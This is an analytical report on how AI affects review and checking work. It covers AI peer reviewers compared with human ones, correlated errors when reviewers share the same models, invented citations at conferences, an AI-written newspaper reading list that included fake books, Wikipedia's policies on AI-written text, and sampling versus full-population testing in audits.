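Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists, who worked in the papers' subfields, judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

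| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer by a statistically significant margin, and the other two roughly matched that reviewer. These models date from late 2025, and their successors may well do better.

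A reviewer who raises only a few strong points scores better on these percentages. The researchers limited the AI models to five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews averaged 8.8. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did. An editor who wants a short list of serious problems might prefer the AI, but an author who wants to fix everything would miss many problems without the human review.

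About a quarter of the AI models' criticisms did not appear in any human review, and the scientists judged 82 percent of these to be correct. One AI reviewer could therefore add something to a human panel, but each additional one would add less, because AI reviewers repeat one another much more than people do. The models often misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material in long papers and supplements, and exaggerated small faults. But the importance of a fault is partly a matter of opinion, and two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60 percent of the time.

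Researchers need papers with known errors to measure what a reviewer misses, as in the code review experiments, because rating a reviewer's criticisms covers only the problems the reviewer raised. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR. For example, one edit changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but left the correct number elsewhere. Two AI models found 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check the paper's claims. They also gave average scores of at least 7 out of 10 to groups of papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had not seen.

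Alharbi's audit appeared in August 2026 but used two older models with downloadable weights, so it doesn't show how well the leading models perform. Google had reported much better results in June. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI on 29 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions of mathematics and computer science papers. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 of them from a single request. Google's tool found 26 using the same model, but it divides a paper into sections and puts more effort into the difficult ones. Biswas and colleagues got a similar benefit from extra steps when they tested the AAAI system on errors that an AI had planted in published papers.

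| Test | Errors to find | Simple request | With extra instructions or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | 145 planted contradictions and false claims | 12.1% | 22.2% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted weaknesses of several kinds | 42.9% | 63.9% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real mathematical errors | 55.2% | 89.7% |

The rows can't be compared directly, because the tests used different errors as well as different models. But each test found a large gain from asking the AI to work more thoroughly. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot with a one-line request is likely to get a much worse check than the same model could provide. The developers of the AAAI and Google systems tested their own products. The table also counts only errors found, so it doesn't penalize false alarms.

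None of the three tests asked human reviewers to find the same errors, and they might not have found many of them. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Reviewers are usually short of time, and many don't try to check every step of a proof.

Google also offered its tool to authors before they submitted papers to ICML and to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers across the two conferences. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35 percent said the tool had found a significant gap in their theory, and 31 percent said they ran new experiments because of its review. Of the 124 STOC authors who answered, 12 percent reported a significant gap. The authors the tool helped most may have been more likely to answer.

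Using AI before submission avoids some of the problems with AI-written reviews, because authors choose to use it and no reviewer delegates their judgement to it. Authors still have to sort good advice from bad. Only 65 percent of ICML respondents and 56 percent of STOC respondents said the tool's feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and it sometimes marked correct proofs as wrong. Authors can usually spot such mistakes faster than reviewers can, because they already know how the proof is supposed to work.

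## Do reviewers who use the same AI still count as separate reviewers?

Reviewers who use the same AI are only partly separate, because they tend to miss the same faults. Three of them may be worth less than two who work separately. Reviews of the same scientific paper now repeat each other more than they used to. Using different AI models removes only some of the shared mistakes. But people also share blind spots, and an AI that reads the work separately can catch faults they all miss.

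### What an extra reviewer is worth

Suppose three colleagues review the shop app's postage code, and each catches 60 percent of the faults. If their errors are independent, one reviewer missing a fault doesn't make the others more likely to miss it, and all three miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent of the faults. If they always missed the same faults, the group would miss 40 percent, the same as a single reviewer.

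Now suppose that on half of the faults, all three go along with the same AI's reading of the code, which also catches 60 percent. On those faults they act as one reviewer, so the share they miss altogether is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.064 = 0.232

The three reviewers together now miss more than three times as many faults as before, even though no individual reviewer got worse. A group of n independent reviewers would miss a fraction 0.4^n of the faults. Since 0.4^1.6 is about 0.23, these three catch about as many faults as 1.6 independent reviewers would.

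| Share of faults on which all three follow the AI | Faults missed | Equivalent number of independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 9.8% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 14.8% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 23.2% | 1.6 |
| 75% | 31.6% | 1.3 |
| All | 40.0% | 1.0 |

Adding more reviewers who use the same AI barely helps. If they follow it on half the faults, even a hundred of them will miss 20 percent, because on that half they all miss whatever the AI misses.

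The calculation assumes that all faults are equally hard to find, that a fault gets fixed if one reviewer spots it, and that people who follow the AI add nothing to what it found. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment added almost nothing, but other reviewers may do better. The result also depends on how many faults the AI catches. If it caught 90 percent instead of 60, the three reviewers would miss 8.2 percent of faults. If it caught more than 93.6 percent, following it would find more faults than three independent readings.

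People have always shared sources, and *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes how shared decision aids can make people's judgements alike. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper about forecasting, the new element is a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. If three reviewers ask the same chatbot and then make the same complaint, an editor who doesn't know they did so will probably take their agreement as strong evidence.

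### Are reviewers making the same criticisms?

In ICML's trial, limited AI use hardly changed average scores, but averages can't show whether reviewers found the same faults. Checking this means recognising when two reviewers have described the same problem in different words. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) did this for about 510,000 reviews from three machine-learning conferences and five journal sources.

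A language model first read each review separately and listed its criticisms, with one entry for each problem that needed its own fix. Then, using only the lists for a given paper, the model grouped criticisms of the same problem in the same part of the paper. For example, "the sample is too small" and "forty patients can't support this conclusion" would count as one problem, but complaints about two different missing experiments would count as two.

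Gusev then divided the number of problems that two reviews shared by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raises four problems, another raises eight, and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/4, or 25 percent.

| Reviews at ICLR | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between two reviews of a paper | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems raised per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Different problems raised by three reviews together | 19.9 | 19.0 |
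| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Overlap between reviews nearly doubled in a year, but three reviewers together still raised about 95 percent as many different problems as before. A third review now adds about 11 percent fewer new problems, which is a real loss, but the third reviewer is still far from redundant.

Overlap at ICLR was about 9 to 11 percent from 2020 to 2025, although Gusev had only the final reviews for those years and used reviews from the discussion stage for the later two years. Overlap also rose at ICML, from 8.4 percent in 2025 to 11.6 percent in 2026, and at the journals of F1000 and PLOS. It rose only slightly at NeurIPS and hardly changed at the journal *BMC Medicine*.

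To see whether AI was involved, Gusev ran a detector of AI-written text on the reviews. Gusev compared reviews of the same paper, since any reviewer will complain about an obvious flaw. At ICLR, pairs of flagged reviews overlapped more than pairs of unflagged reviews, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. At the journals, the gap was 5.4 points.

Similar wording seems to explain little of the extra overlap between AI-flagged reviews. When Gusev had a model reword human reviews without changing their content, overlap rose by less than one point. The detector also doesn't seem to be simply favouring reviewers who raise common complaints. If it were, reviews with high detector scores would have overlapped more than others before ChatGPT existed, and they did not.

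AI-flagged reviews don't explain the whole rise, because overlap between unflagged reviews at ICLR also increased, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent. Some people who wrote unflagged reviews may have taken their points from a chatbot and written them up themselves. ICLR also changed its review form in 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which may have steered reviewers towards the same major problems.

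The measurement itself depends on AI. A comparison with people's own lists of criticisms showed that the model rarely overlooked one, but Gusev could check how the model grouped the criticisms only against three other language models, which may share its mistakes. More overlap also isn't necessarily bad, because if AI helped every reviewer notice the same fatal flaw, overlap would rise and the review would be better.

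### Shared judgements or shared phrases?

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared whole reviews instead of single criticisms. They used all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, about a fifth of which Pangram had classed as fully AI-written. They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content and wording, and compared the embeddings of reviews of different papers. The average similarity was 0.486 among AI-written reviews and 0.467 among the rest.

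The difference is small. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values, was 0.29. If the values follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-written reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The result was still highly statistically significant because the AI-written reviews alone form more than 100 million pairs.

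The similarity is also partly stylistic. Reviews of two different papers can't describe the same fault, so much of their similarity comes from habitual phrasing and from questions that would fit almost any paper. When Baumann and colleagues had Claude write reviews, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared for 21.7 percent of papers. No phrase was nearly as common in the conference's own reviews. But the effect grew slightly, to 0.35, when they looked only at the weaknesses and questions, so boilerplate in the summaries doesn't fully explain it.

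*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) likewise warns that embeddings may capture differences in style rather than substance. Gusev's data support the warning. Between 2026 and 2027, the embedding similarity of reviews of the same ICLR paper hardly changed, while the overlap in their criticisms nearly doubled.

The effect was much larger when AI agents reviewed 60 papers without human help. Their reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews (Cohen's d = 1.47). The agents' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with people's scores. Cortes and Lawrence's figures for NeurIPS in 2014 imply a correlation of about 0.46 between two human reviewers (1.28 / 2.79). The agents therefore agreed with each other about as much as people do, but their shared judgments mostly differed from people's, at least in this small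 sample. Baumann and colleagues also found that presentation alone can raise an AI reviewer's scores.

### Do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

If AI reviewers preferred AI-written papers, several reviewers could share that bias without knowing it. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, using vocabulary typical of language models to identify AI-assisted texts. At ICLR, where scores run from 1 to 10, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews did, by 0.25 points for papers without AI assistance and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. At first, the larger difference for AI-assisted papers seemed to show such a preference.

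The extra 0.38 points can be explained without favouritism, because AI-assisted reviews were more generous to weak papers of every kind and a larger share of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers give every weak paper an extra half point and score strong papers as other reviewers do. If 60 percent of AI-assisted papers and 20 percent of other papers are weak, the AI-assisted papers gain 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 points on average and the others gain 0.10. The AI-assisted papers gain 0.20 points more, even though the reviewers treated every weak paper alike.

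Sharma and colleagues tested this by comparing both kinds of review of the same paper, which removes differences between papers. The apparent preference shrank from 0.38 points to 0.10 and fell just short of statistical significance. They also found no significant preference when they used a separate human review to sort the papers into four levels of quality. But each of those groups contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, so they could have missed a modest preference. Another of their analyses did find a preference among papers of middling quality.

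General leniency may do more damage than favouritism would, because it affects more papers. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, review papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. People who used AI still distinguished between weak and strong papers, though less sharply than people who didn't. Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels out much of the difference between their individual opinions, but not leniency they all got from the same AI.

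### Different models, similar mistakes

Giving each reviewer a different AI may not fully solve this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas chance would predict a third. On a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

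Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the official answer to a question is mistaken, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of r, the formula is

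independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The panel is worth k independent votes if r is 0 and one vote if r is 1. Kohli measured r at 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

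Later studies mostly agree. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the instructions or the training run did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI to check labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of models and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so switching to another family helped in that study. The panel also outperformed each of its members, which Kohli's panels mostly did not do.

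These studies counted votes, but a reviewer's job is usually to find faults, and one person who finds a serious fault can persuade the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so someone who could recognise the right answer would gain a lot from asking all of them.

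For scientific review, the most direct evidence comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The researchers paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another and calculated what share of the pairs made the same point. The share was about 21 percent for two AI reviewers and 3 percent for two people. Part of that gap exists because the AI reviewers wrote shorter lists. If two reviewers share two points, those make up 2 of the 16 possible pairs when each reviewer lists four criticisms, but only 2 of 81 when each lists nine.

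Another of their measures avoids this problem. One AI reviewer raised about 27 percent of the points in a human review, and three AI reviewers from different companies together raised 46 percent. Three independent reviewers who each raised 27 percent would together have raised about 61 percent (1 − 0.73³), so the three AI reviewers raised about as many of the points as two independent reviewers would have.

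### People are not independent either

Human reviewers also have much in common. Scientists in the same field learn from the same textbooks, admire the same methods and follow the same fashions. Some faults are hard for anyone to find. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the questions the models answered. That is higher than the figure for the models, but the comparison favours people because a majority of people decided which answers were right.

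This weakens the case against sharing an AI, since the reviewers had less independence to lose. Suppose the three colleagues each catch 90 percent of the easy faults and 30 percent of the hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each still catches 60 percent overall, but without AI the three together miss 17.2 percent instead of 6.4 percent. If they then follow the same AI on half of the faults, they miss 28.6 percent. Sharing an AI raises the number of missed faults by about two thirds, instead of more than tripling it.

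An AI can even add an independent check if it tends to miss different faults than the people do. If it reads the postage code as a fourth reviewer, its errors are independent of the other reviewers' errors, and the three people still do their own reading, the group misses 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent, of the faults. That compares with 23.2 percent when the people followed the same AI. However, people have several reasons to leave the work to the AI.

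AI reviewers seem to look for different things than people do. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had models from three companies review 300 ICLR papers. The models complained more often about missing comparisons with existing methods, while people more often raised computational cost. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, an AI's criticisms matched a person's in about 5 percent of pairs, close to the 3 percent for two people. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would therefore leave the panel nearly as diverse as before.

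AI advice can also make people's errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which AI help made people more accurate and reduced a score for shared errors from 47.1 to 25.7. Combining several people's diagnoses then improved accuracy by more than it did without AI, likely because the AI had corrected mistakes that many people shared, leaving mostly individual ones. In a guessing game described in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI did better than groups of only people or only AI, and people made more unique guesses when AI took part.

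These benefits depend on a mixture of people and AI, and nobody ensures that mixture when each reviewer decides privately whether to use a chatbot. In Gusev's data, the detector flagged both reviews in 21 percent of pairs of ICLR reviews in 2026 and in 40 percent in 2027, although AI may only have polished the wording of some flagged reviews.

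## What happens to editing and fact-checking when AI drafts the text?

Reviewers who consult the same AI can all miss the same error. Editors working in sequence can also miss one because each assumes someone else has checked the facts. AI makes that assumption riskier, since a writer can now produce clean, confident copy without looking anything up. Most of the evidence from newsrooms is case reports, which show how checking fails but not how often. Scientific publishing has better data on one kind of error, references to papers that don't exist. Recent audits found such references in roughly 1 to 5 percent of papers at several leading conferences.

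### How editors decide what to check

No editor has time to verify every sentence, so editors and fact-checkers look for signs of trouble. A desk editor, who runs a section such as food or politics, relies largely on who wrote the story, and asks more questions if the writer is a stranger or the argument is muddled. A fact-checker, at the outlets that employ one, starts with claims that are surprising, damaging to somebody or unsourced. A copy editor who finds one misspelt surname will check the others, because the writer may have been careless with those too.

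AI-written copy rarely contains misspelt surnames, which used to warn editors that a writer had been careless. It also tends to be full of job titles, dates and quotations, which used to suggest that the writer had done some research. Reviewers of AI-written code have lost similar clues. An editor can still ask where a quotation came from, but that takes longer than noticing a clumsy sentence.

### Ten books that nobody wrote

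In May 2025 two American newspapers published "Heat Index", a guide to summer activities that included a list of 15 books. The list recommended *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir, real novelists who never wrote those books. Only five of the 15 books existed, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*.

The list came from Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer who wrote late at night after a day job. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, report that he asked ChatGPT for recommendations and did not check them. He sent his first draft to King Features, a company that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers, and it apparently accepted the draft without substantive changes. King Features had a strict policy against AI-written content, but Buscaglia had not disclosed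 that he used AI. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, reports that it was unclear who at the company was responsible for editing his work.

The Chicago Sun-Times could have caught the mistake next. But Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the paper's circulation department bought the guide to save money, without the newsroom's involvement. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes a spokesman for the paper's owner, who said nobody there reviewed inserts from King Features because "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". The Philadelphia Inquirer also had its name on the cover, but its journalists had no role in editing the guide either, according to the paper's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated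 content* (2025).

Almost any check would have caught the fake titles. Only five of the 15 were real, so an editor who looked up two at random would have had a just over 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake. A book blogger spotted the fakes the day after the Sun-Times published them and four days after the Inquirer did.

The case is weak evidence that fluent prose fools editors, since no editor at either newspaper read it. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) notes that the Sun-Times had recently cut its editorial staff by 20 percent, but the paper had not been reviewing these inserts before the cuts either. AI made the lack of review more harmful, because a hurried writer who copied titles from publishers' catalogues might have produced a dull list, but the books would have existed.

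The Sun-Times now requires its standards team and newsroom editors to review licensed material, and it no longer presents that material as its own journalists' work.

Other errors in the guide were harder to spot. An article about hammocks quoted Mark Ellison as a coordinator for Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison is real and works in that region, but he told Beres and Warzel that he had never worked for the park service or spoken to Buscaglia. A fact-checker would have had to contact Ellison or the park to catch the error. Readers noticed the novels because far more people know what Andy Weir has written than who works for a national park. The failures that become public are probably the ones that are easiest to notice, which is another reason not to estimate a failure rate from them.

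### Counting invented references

References are easier to audit than quotations, because the auditor only has to check whether the cited work exists. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its software flags any reference it can't find online, and a person then judges whether the error looks like an AI's. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 confirmed cases in 53 papers, each read by at least three reviewers.

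Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, give a fuller account of their method. They extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They then narrowed these to references that mentioned the same conferences or a large preprint archive, and software compared each cited title with the titles in several databases:

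similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other / length of the longer title)

A 60-character title with three wrong letters scores 1 − 3/60 = 0.95. The software flagged a reference if no title in the databases scored at least 0.9. This left 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, which the researchers searched for by hand. They called a reference invented only if they found no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two details, such as the authors and the page numbers, matched no reliable source.

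Only 295 of the 2,950 flagged papers contained an invented reference. Many of the others were flagged because software had misread the PDF. The true number of affected papers is probably higher, because the search covered only some of the references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

Two other audits used different definitions. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted works that don't exist and works with substantially wrong author lists, but not minor errors such as a wrong year. An audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), checked references with an identifying number.

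| Papers | Share with invented references | How the auditors confirmed them |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 0.28% had at least one | By hand |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 2.59% had at least one | By hand |
| NeurIPS, 2025 (GPTZero) | 1.1% had at least one | By hand |
| NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 (Russinovich and colleagues) | About 5% had at least two | Databases, then web searches |
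| Biomedical papers, early 2026 (*The Lancet*) | 0.36% had at least one | Software, then by hand |

The two NeurIPS figures are far apart. GPTZero listed only confirmed cases and presented them as a minimum, while Russinovich and colleagues described theirs as "likely". Even a very accurate detector can inflate such a count. If a paper has 60 references, all real, and the software wrongly flags one reference in 200, the paper has a nearly 4 percent chance of getting two or more false flags. GPTZero states that its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed references, but it says only that the false-alarm rate is "higher", without giving a figure.

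One researcher retracted an estimate for this reason. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17 percent of the references in 50 surveys of AI research did not lead to a source. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) replaced that figure with 0.14 percent, or 13 invented references out of 9,012. The original software had read the references from PDFs and often attached stray text to the end of an identifying number, which broke the link. İlter found that none of the references it had flagged as phantoms was invented. Nine of the 13 invented references were in papers whose reference lists the software had failed to read at all.

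The surveys were preprints, so the corrected figure doesn't measure peer review, but it is a reason to trust the hand-checked counts more. The rise from 2024 to 2025 in Sakai and colleagues' data looks real, since they applied the same method to both years. The *Lancet* audit found a similar rise, from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Neither audit can prove that an AI invented a particular reference. Some references may come from paper mills, which sell fake research, and authors can copy a bad reference from a database without knowing it.

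### Why reviewers missed them

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies GPTZero's 100 cases and argues that they defeat the quick checks a reviewer might make. Some credit an invented paper to researchers a specialist would recognise. Others include a link to a real but different paper, which may satisfy a reviewer who clicks on it.

That may explain some of the cases, but Ansari examined only the references and did not ask the reviewers. Anyone who read the references would have recognized several as fake. One accepted paper cited work by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another cited John Doe and Jane Smith. The simpler explanation is that reviewers rarely read the reference list. The *Lancet* team made a similar point, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. About one in four references in medical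 journals contains some error, which suggests that reviewers don't routinely check them.

People disagree about how much an invented reference matters. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes and mocks the NeurIPS board's reply that one bad reference need not invalidate a paper's findings. The board is right that a sound experiment stays sound, but the authors have cited something they can't have read, and a reviewer may reasonably wonder what else they left unchecked. Reviewers can therefore treat an invented reference as a sign to look harder, as they once did with clumsy prose. This may not work for long, because authors can run the same software before submission and fix the references without checking anything else.

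### Software that catches what people missed

ACL used such software in 2026 during its final checks on accepted papers. Reviewers had already caught many invented references, and the conference had rejected those submissions. The software flagged suspicious references, and senior members of the programme committee looked at every flag. ACL announced that they had confirmed references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers, all of which the conference rejected. Their authors could resubmit through the normal process.

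Badalova and Mayr's test of five reference checkers suggests that the human step was essential. The test used 104 references from three documents, and 33 of those references had problems. The checkers missed between 1 and 15 of the bad references and wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 good ones. RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built for their audit, missed only one bad reference but wrongly flagged 36 good ones. Its false alarm rate must have been lower in the audit, where fewer than 1 percent of references usually counted as invented, but the audit also defined a problem much more narrowly.

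A checker with many false alarms can still save much work. Sakai and colleagues had at most 4,104 references to look up by hand, about one in 180 of those they extracted. But acting on a flag without checking the reference is dangerous. According to GPTZero, which is working with the organisers, EMNLP's 2026 rules allow the conference to reject a paper over a single unverifiable reference and to bar all its authors from that year's conference and the next.

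Scanning references is also cheap, at about four cents a paper by Russinovich and colleagues' estimate. References are unusual in being this easy to check. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) find in *AI for Auto-Research* that AI generally produces plausible research faster than anyone can show that it is correct. Even with references, software can confirm that a cited paper exists, but somebody still has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim.

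### How Wikipedia polices unreviewed text

Anyone can add an article to Wikipedia without going through an editor, and volunteers check it afterwards if they notice it. Deleting a bad article normally involves a week of discussion, even if a chatbot wrote it in seconds. In August 2025 the volunteers adopted a rule that lets administrators delete some AI-written articles immediately. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that easy generation is "problematic if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

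Wikipedia's speedy deletion policy for AI articles covers pages that a language model wrote and no person seems to have reviewed. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* summarises the two main kinds of evidence that editors accept. One is a phrase that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other is a plainly wrong citation, either to a work that doesn't exist or to one unrelated to the subject, such as research on beetles cited in an article about computer science.

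Editors also keep a list of stylistic signs, including promotional words like "breathtaking" and too many uses of "moreover". *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* explains that they can't delete a page on those grounds alone, which is sensible because plenty of people write that way. A leftover chatbot phrase is much stronger evidence that nobody read the page before posting it, because anyone who had would have removed the phrase. In code review, a silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code. But a contributor can get around the Wikipedia rule by deleting the phrase and leaving every false statement in place.

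Wikipedia's policy has since become stricter. By November 2025, Wikipedia had a separate guideline against using language models to create new articles, according to its WikiProject AI Cleanup. It now largely prohibits using AI to write or rewrite article text. Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* allows editors to undo a series of a person's edits without reviewing each one, once they establish that the person has a history of using AI. Pages that are mainly that person's work can go through a special deletion process.

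The volunteers now judge the author's record instead of the text, much as a desk editor does with a writer who has made mistakes before. The work of checking falls to anyone who wants the text back, who may have to confirm that the sources are reliable and support it, and rewrite it where necessary. This process will remove some accurate edits, because nobody has to read them first, and they will stay out unless someone thinks restoring them is worth the effort.

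## How does AI change the work of audit teams?

AI now does some of the record-checking that junior auditors used to do by hand, and it can check every transaction instead of a sample. Studies of audits in the 2010s link firms' investment in AI to fewer errors in the accounts they approved. But when the UK regulator questioned the six largest firms in 2024, none was formally measuring whether its automated tools made audits better.

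Unlike most editors and conference reviewers, auditors have to gather their own evidence and keep a record of it. They should therefore be among the people most likely to keep checking once AI helps them.

### Who checks what

An audit passes from the juniors who test the records to a manager, then to the partner who signs the audit report and, for a listed company, to a second partner. A regulator may inspect the file months later, but it inspects only a small share of audits.

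Everyone on the team is supposed to show professional scepticism. Auditing standards describe this as a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical look at the evidence. An auditor can't accept a finance director's explanation just because the director seems honest, but doesn't have to assume the director is lying. If a furniture chain books a large sale of sofas on 31 December, a sceptical auditor asks for the delivery note and checks whether the sofas came back in January.

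Auditors often fall short of this even without AI. The *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, by the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), lists the causes of weak audits. Teams relied on the previous year's work and paid too little attention to areas that seemed routine. Senior reviewers got involved too late, or were too close to the detail to step back. Relying on the previous year's work can anchor an auditor's judgment much as seeing an AI's verdict can.

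Audit teams use AI mostly at the bottom layer. The FRC's inspectors now commonly see software that scores transactions for risk or matches them to evidence. They saw little use of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, on the audits they inspected, but some firms have begun to use it to carry out audit procedures and write up the results. In the United States, the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), found generative AI mostly in administrative and research tasks (*Staff Update on Outreach Activities*, 2024, cited in CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*).

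Managers and partners may ask a chatbot about an accounting rule, but they mainly encounter AI through working papers it helped produce. A second partner may therefore read a manager's summary of a junior's account of what software found.

### Checking every transaction

Auditors use samples because nobody has time to examine 100,000 invoices. Sampling works well for widespread errors but badly for rare ones. If 5 percent of the invoices are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. If only 20 invoices are fake, the same sample has about a 1 percent chance of including any.

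Software can compare all 100,000 invoices with orders and payments and pass the odd ones, called exceptions, to a person. Suppose a sensitive setting flags 18 of the 20 fakes and 1 percent of the genuine invoices, while a less sensitive setting flags 10 of the fakes and 0.1 percent of the genuine ones. An auditor needs 15 minutes to examine each flagged invoice.

| Method | Invoices a person examines | Fakes among them | Hours of work |
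|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 60 | Almost always none | 15 |
| Software, sensitive setting | 1,018 | 18 | 255 |
| Software, strict setting | 110 | 10 | 28 |

These figures are invented to illustrate a real trade-off. On the sensitive setting, the auditor has 17 times as much to examine as with the sample, and more than 98 percent of the exceptions are false alarms. The experiments on image searches showed that people tend to miss rare targets, but an auditor who missed 30 percent of the fakes on that list would still find about 13, far more than the sample would reveal. The danger is that a team with 28 hours to spare will pick the strict setting, find ten fakes, and tell the client that it checked everything.

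When auditors use technology-assisted analysis to test individual transactions, US rules require them to investigate the items it identifies, according to CalCPA. The rules don't address AI specifically.

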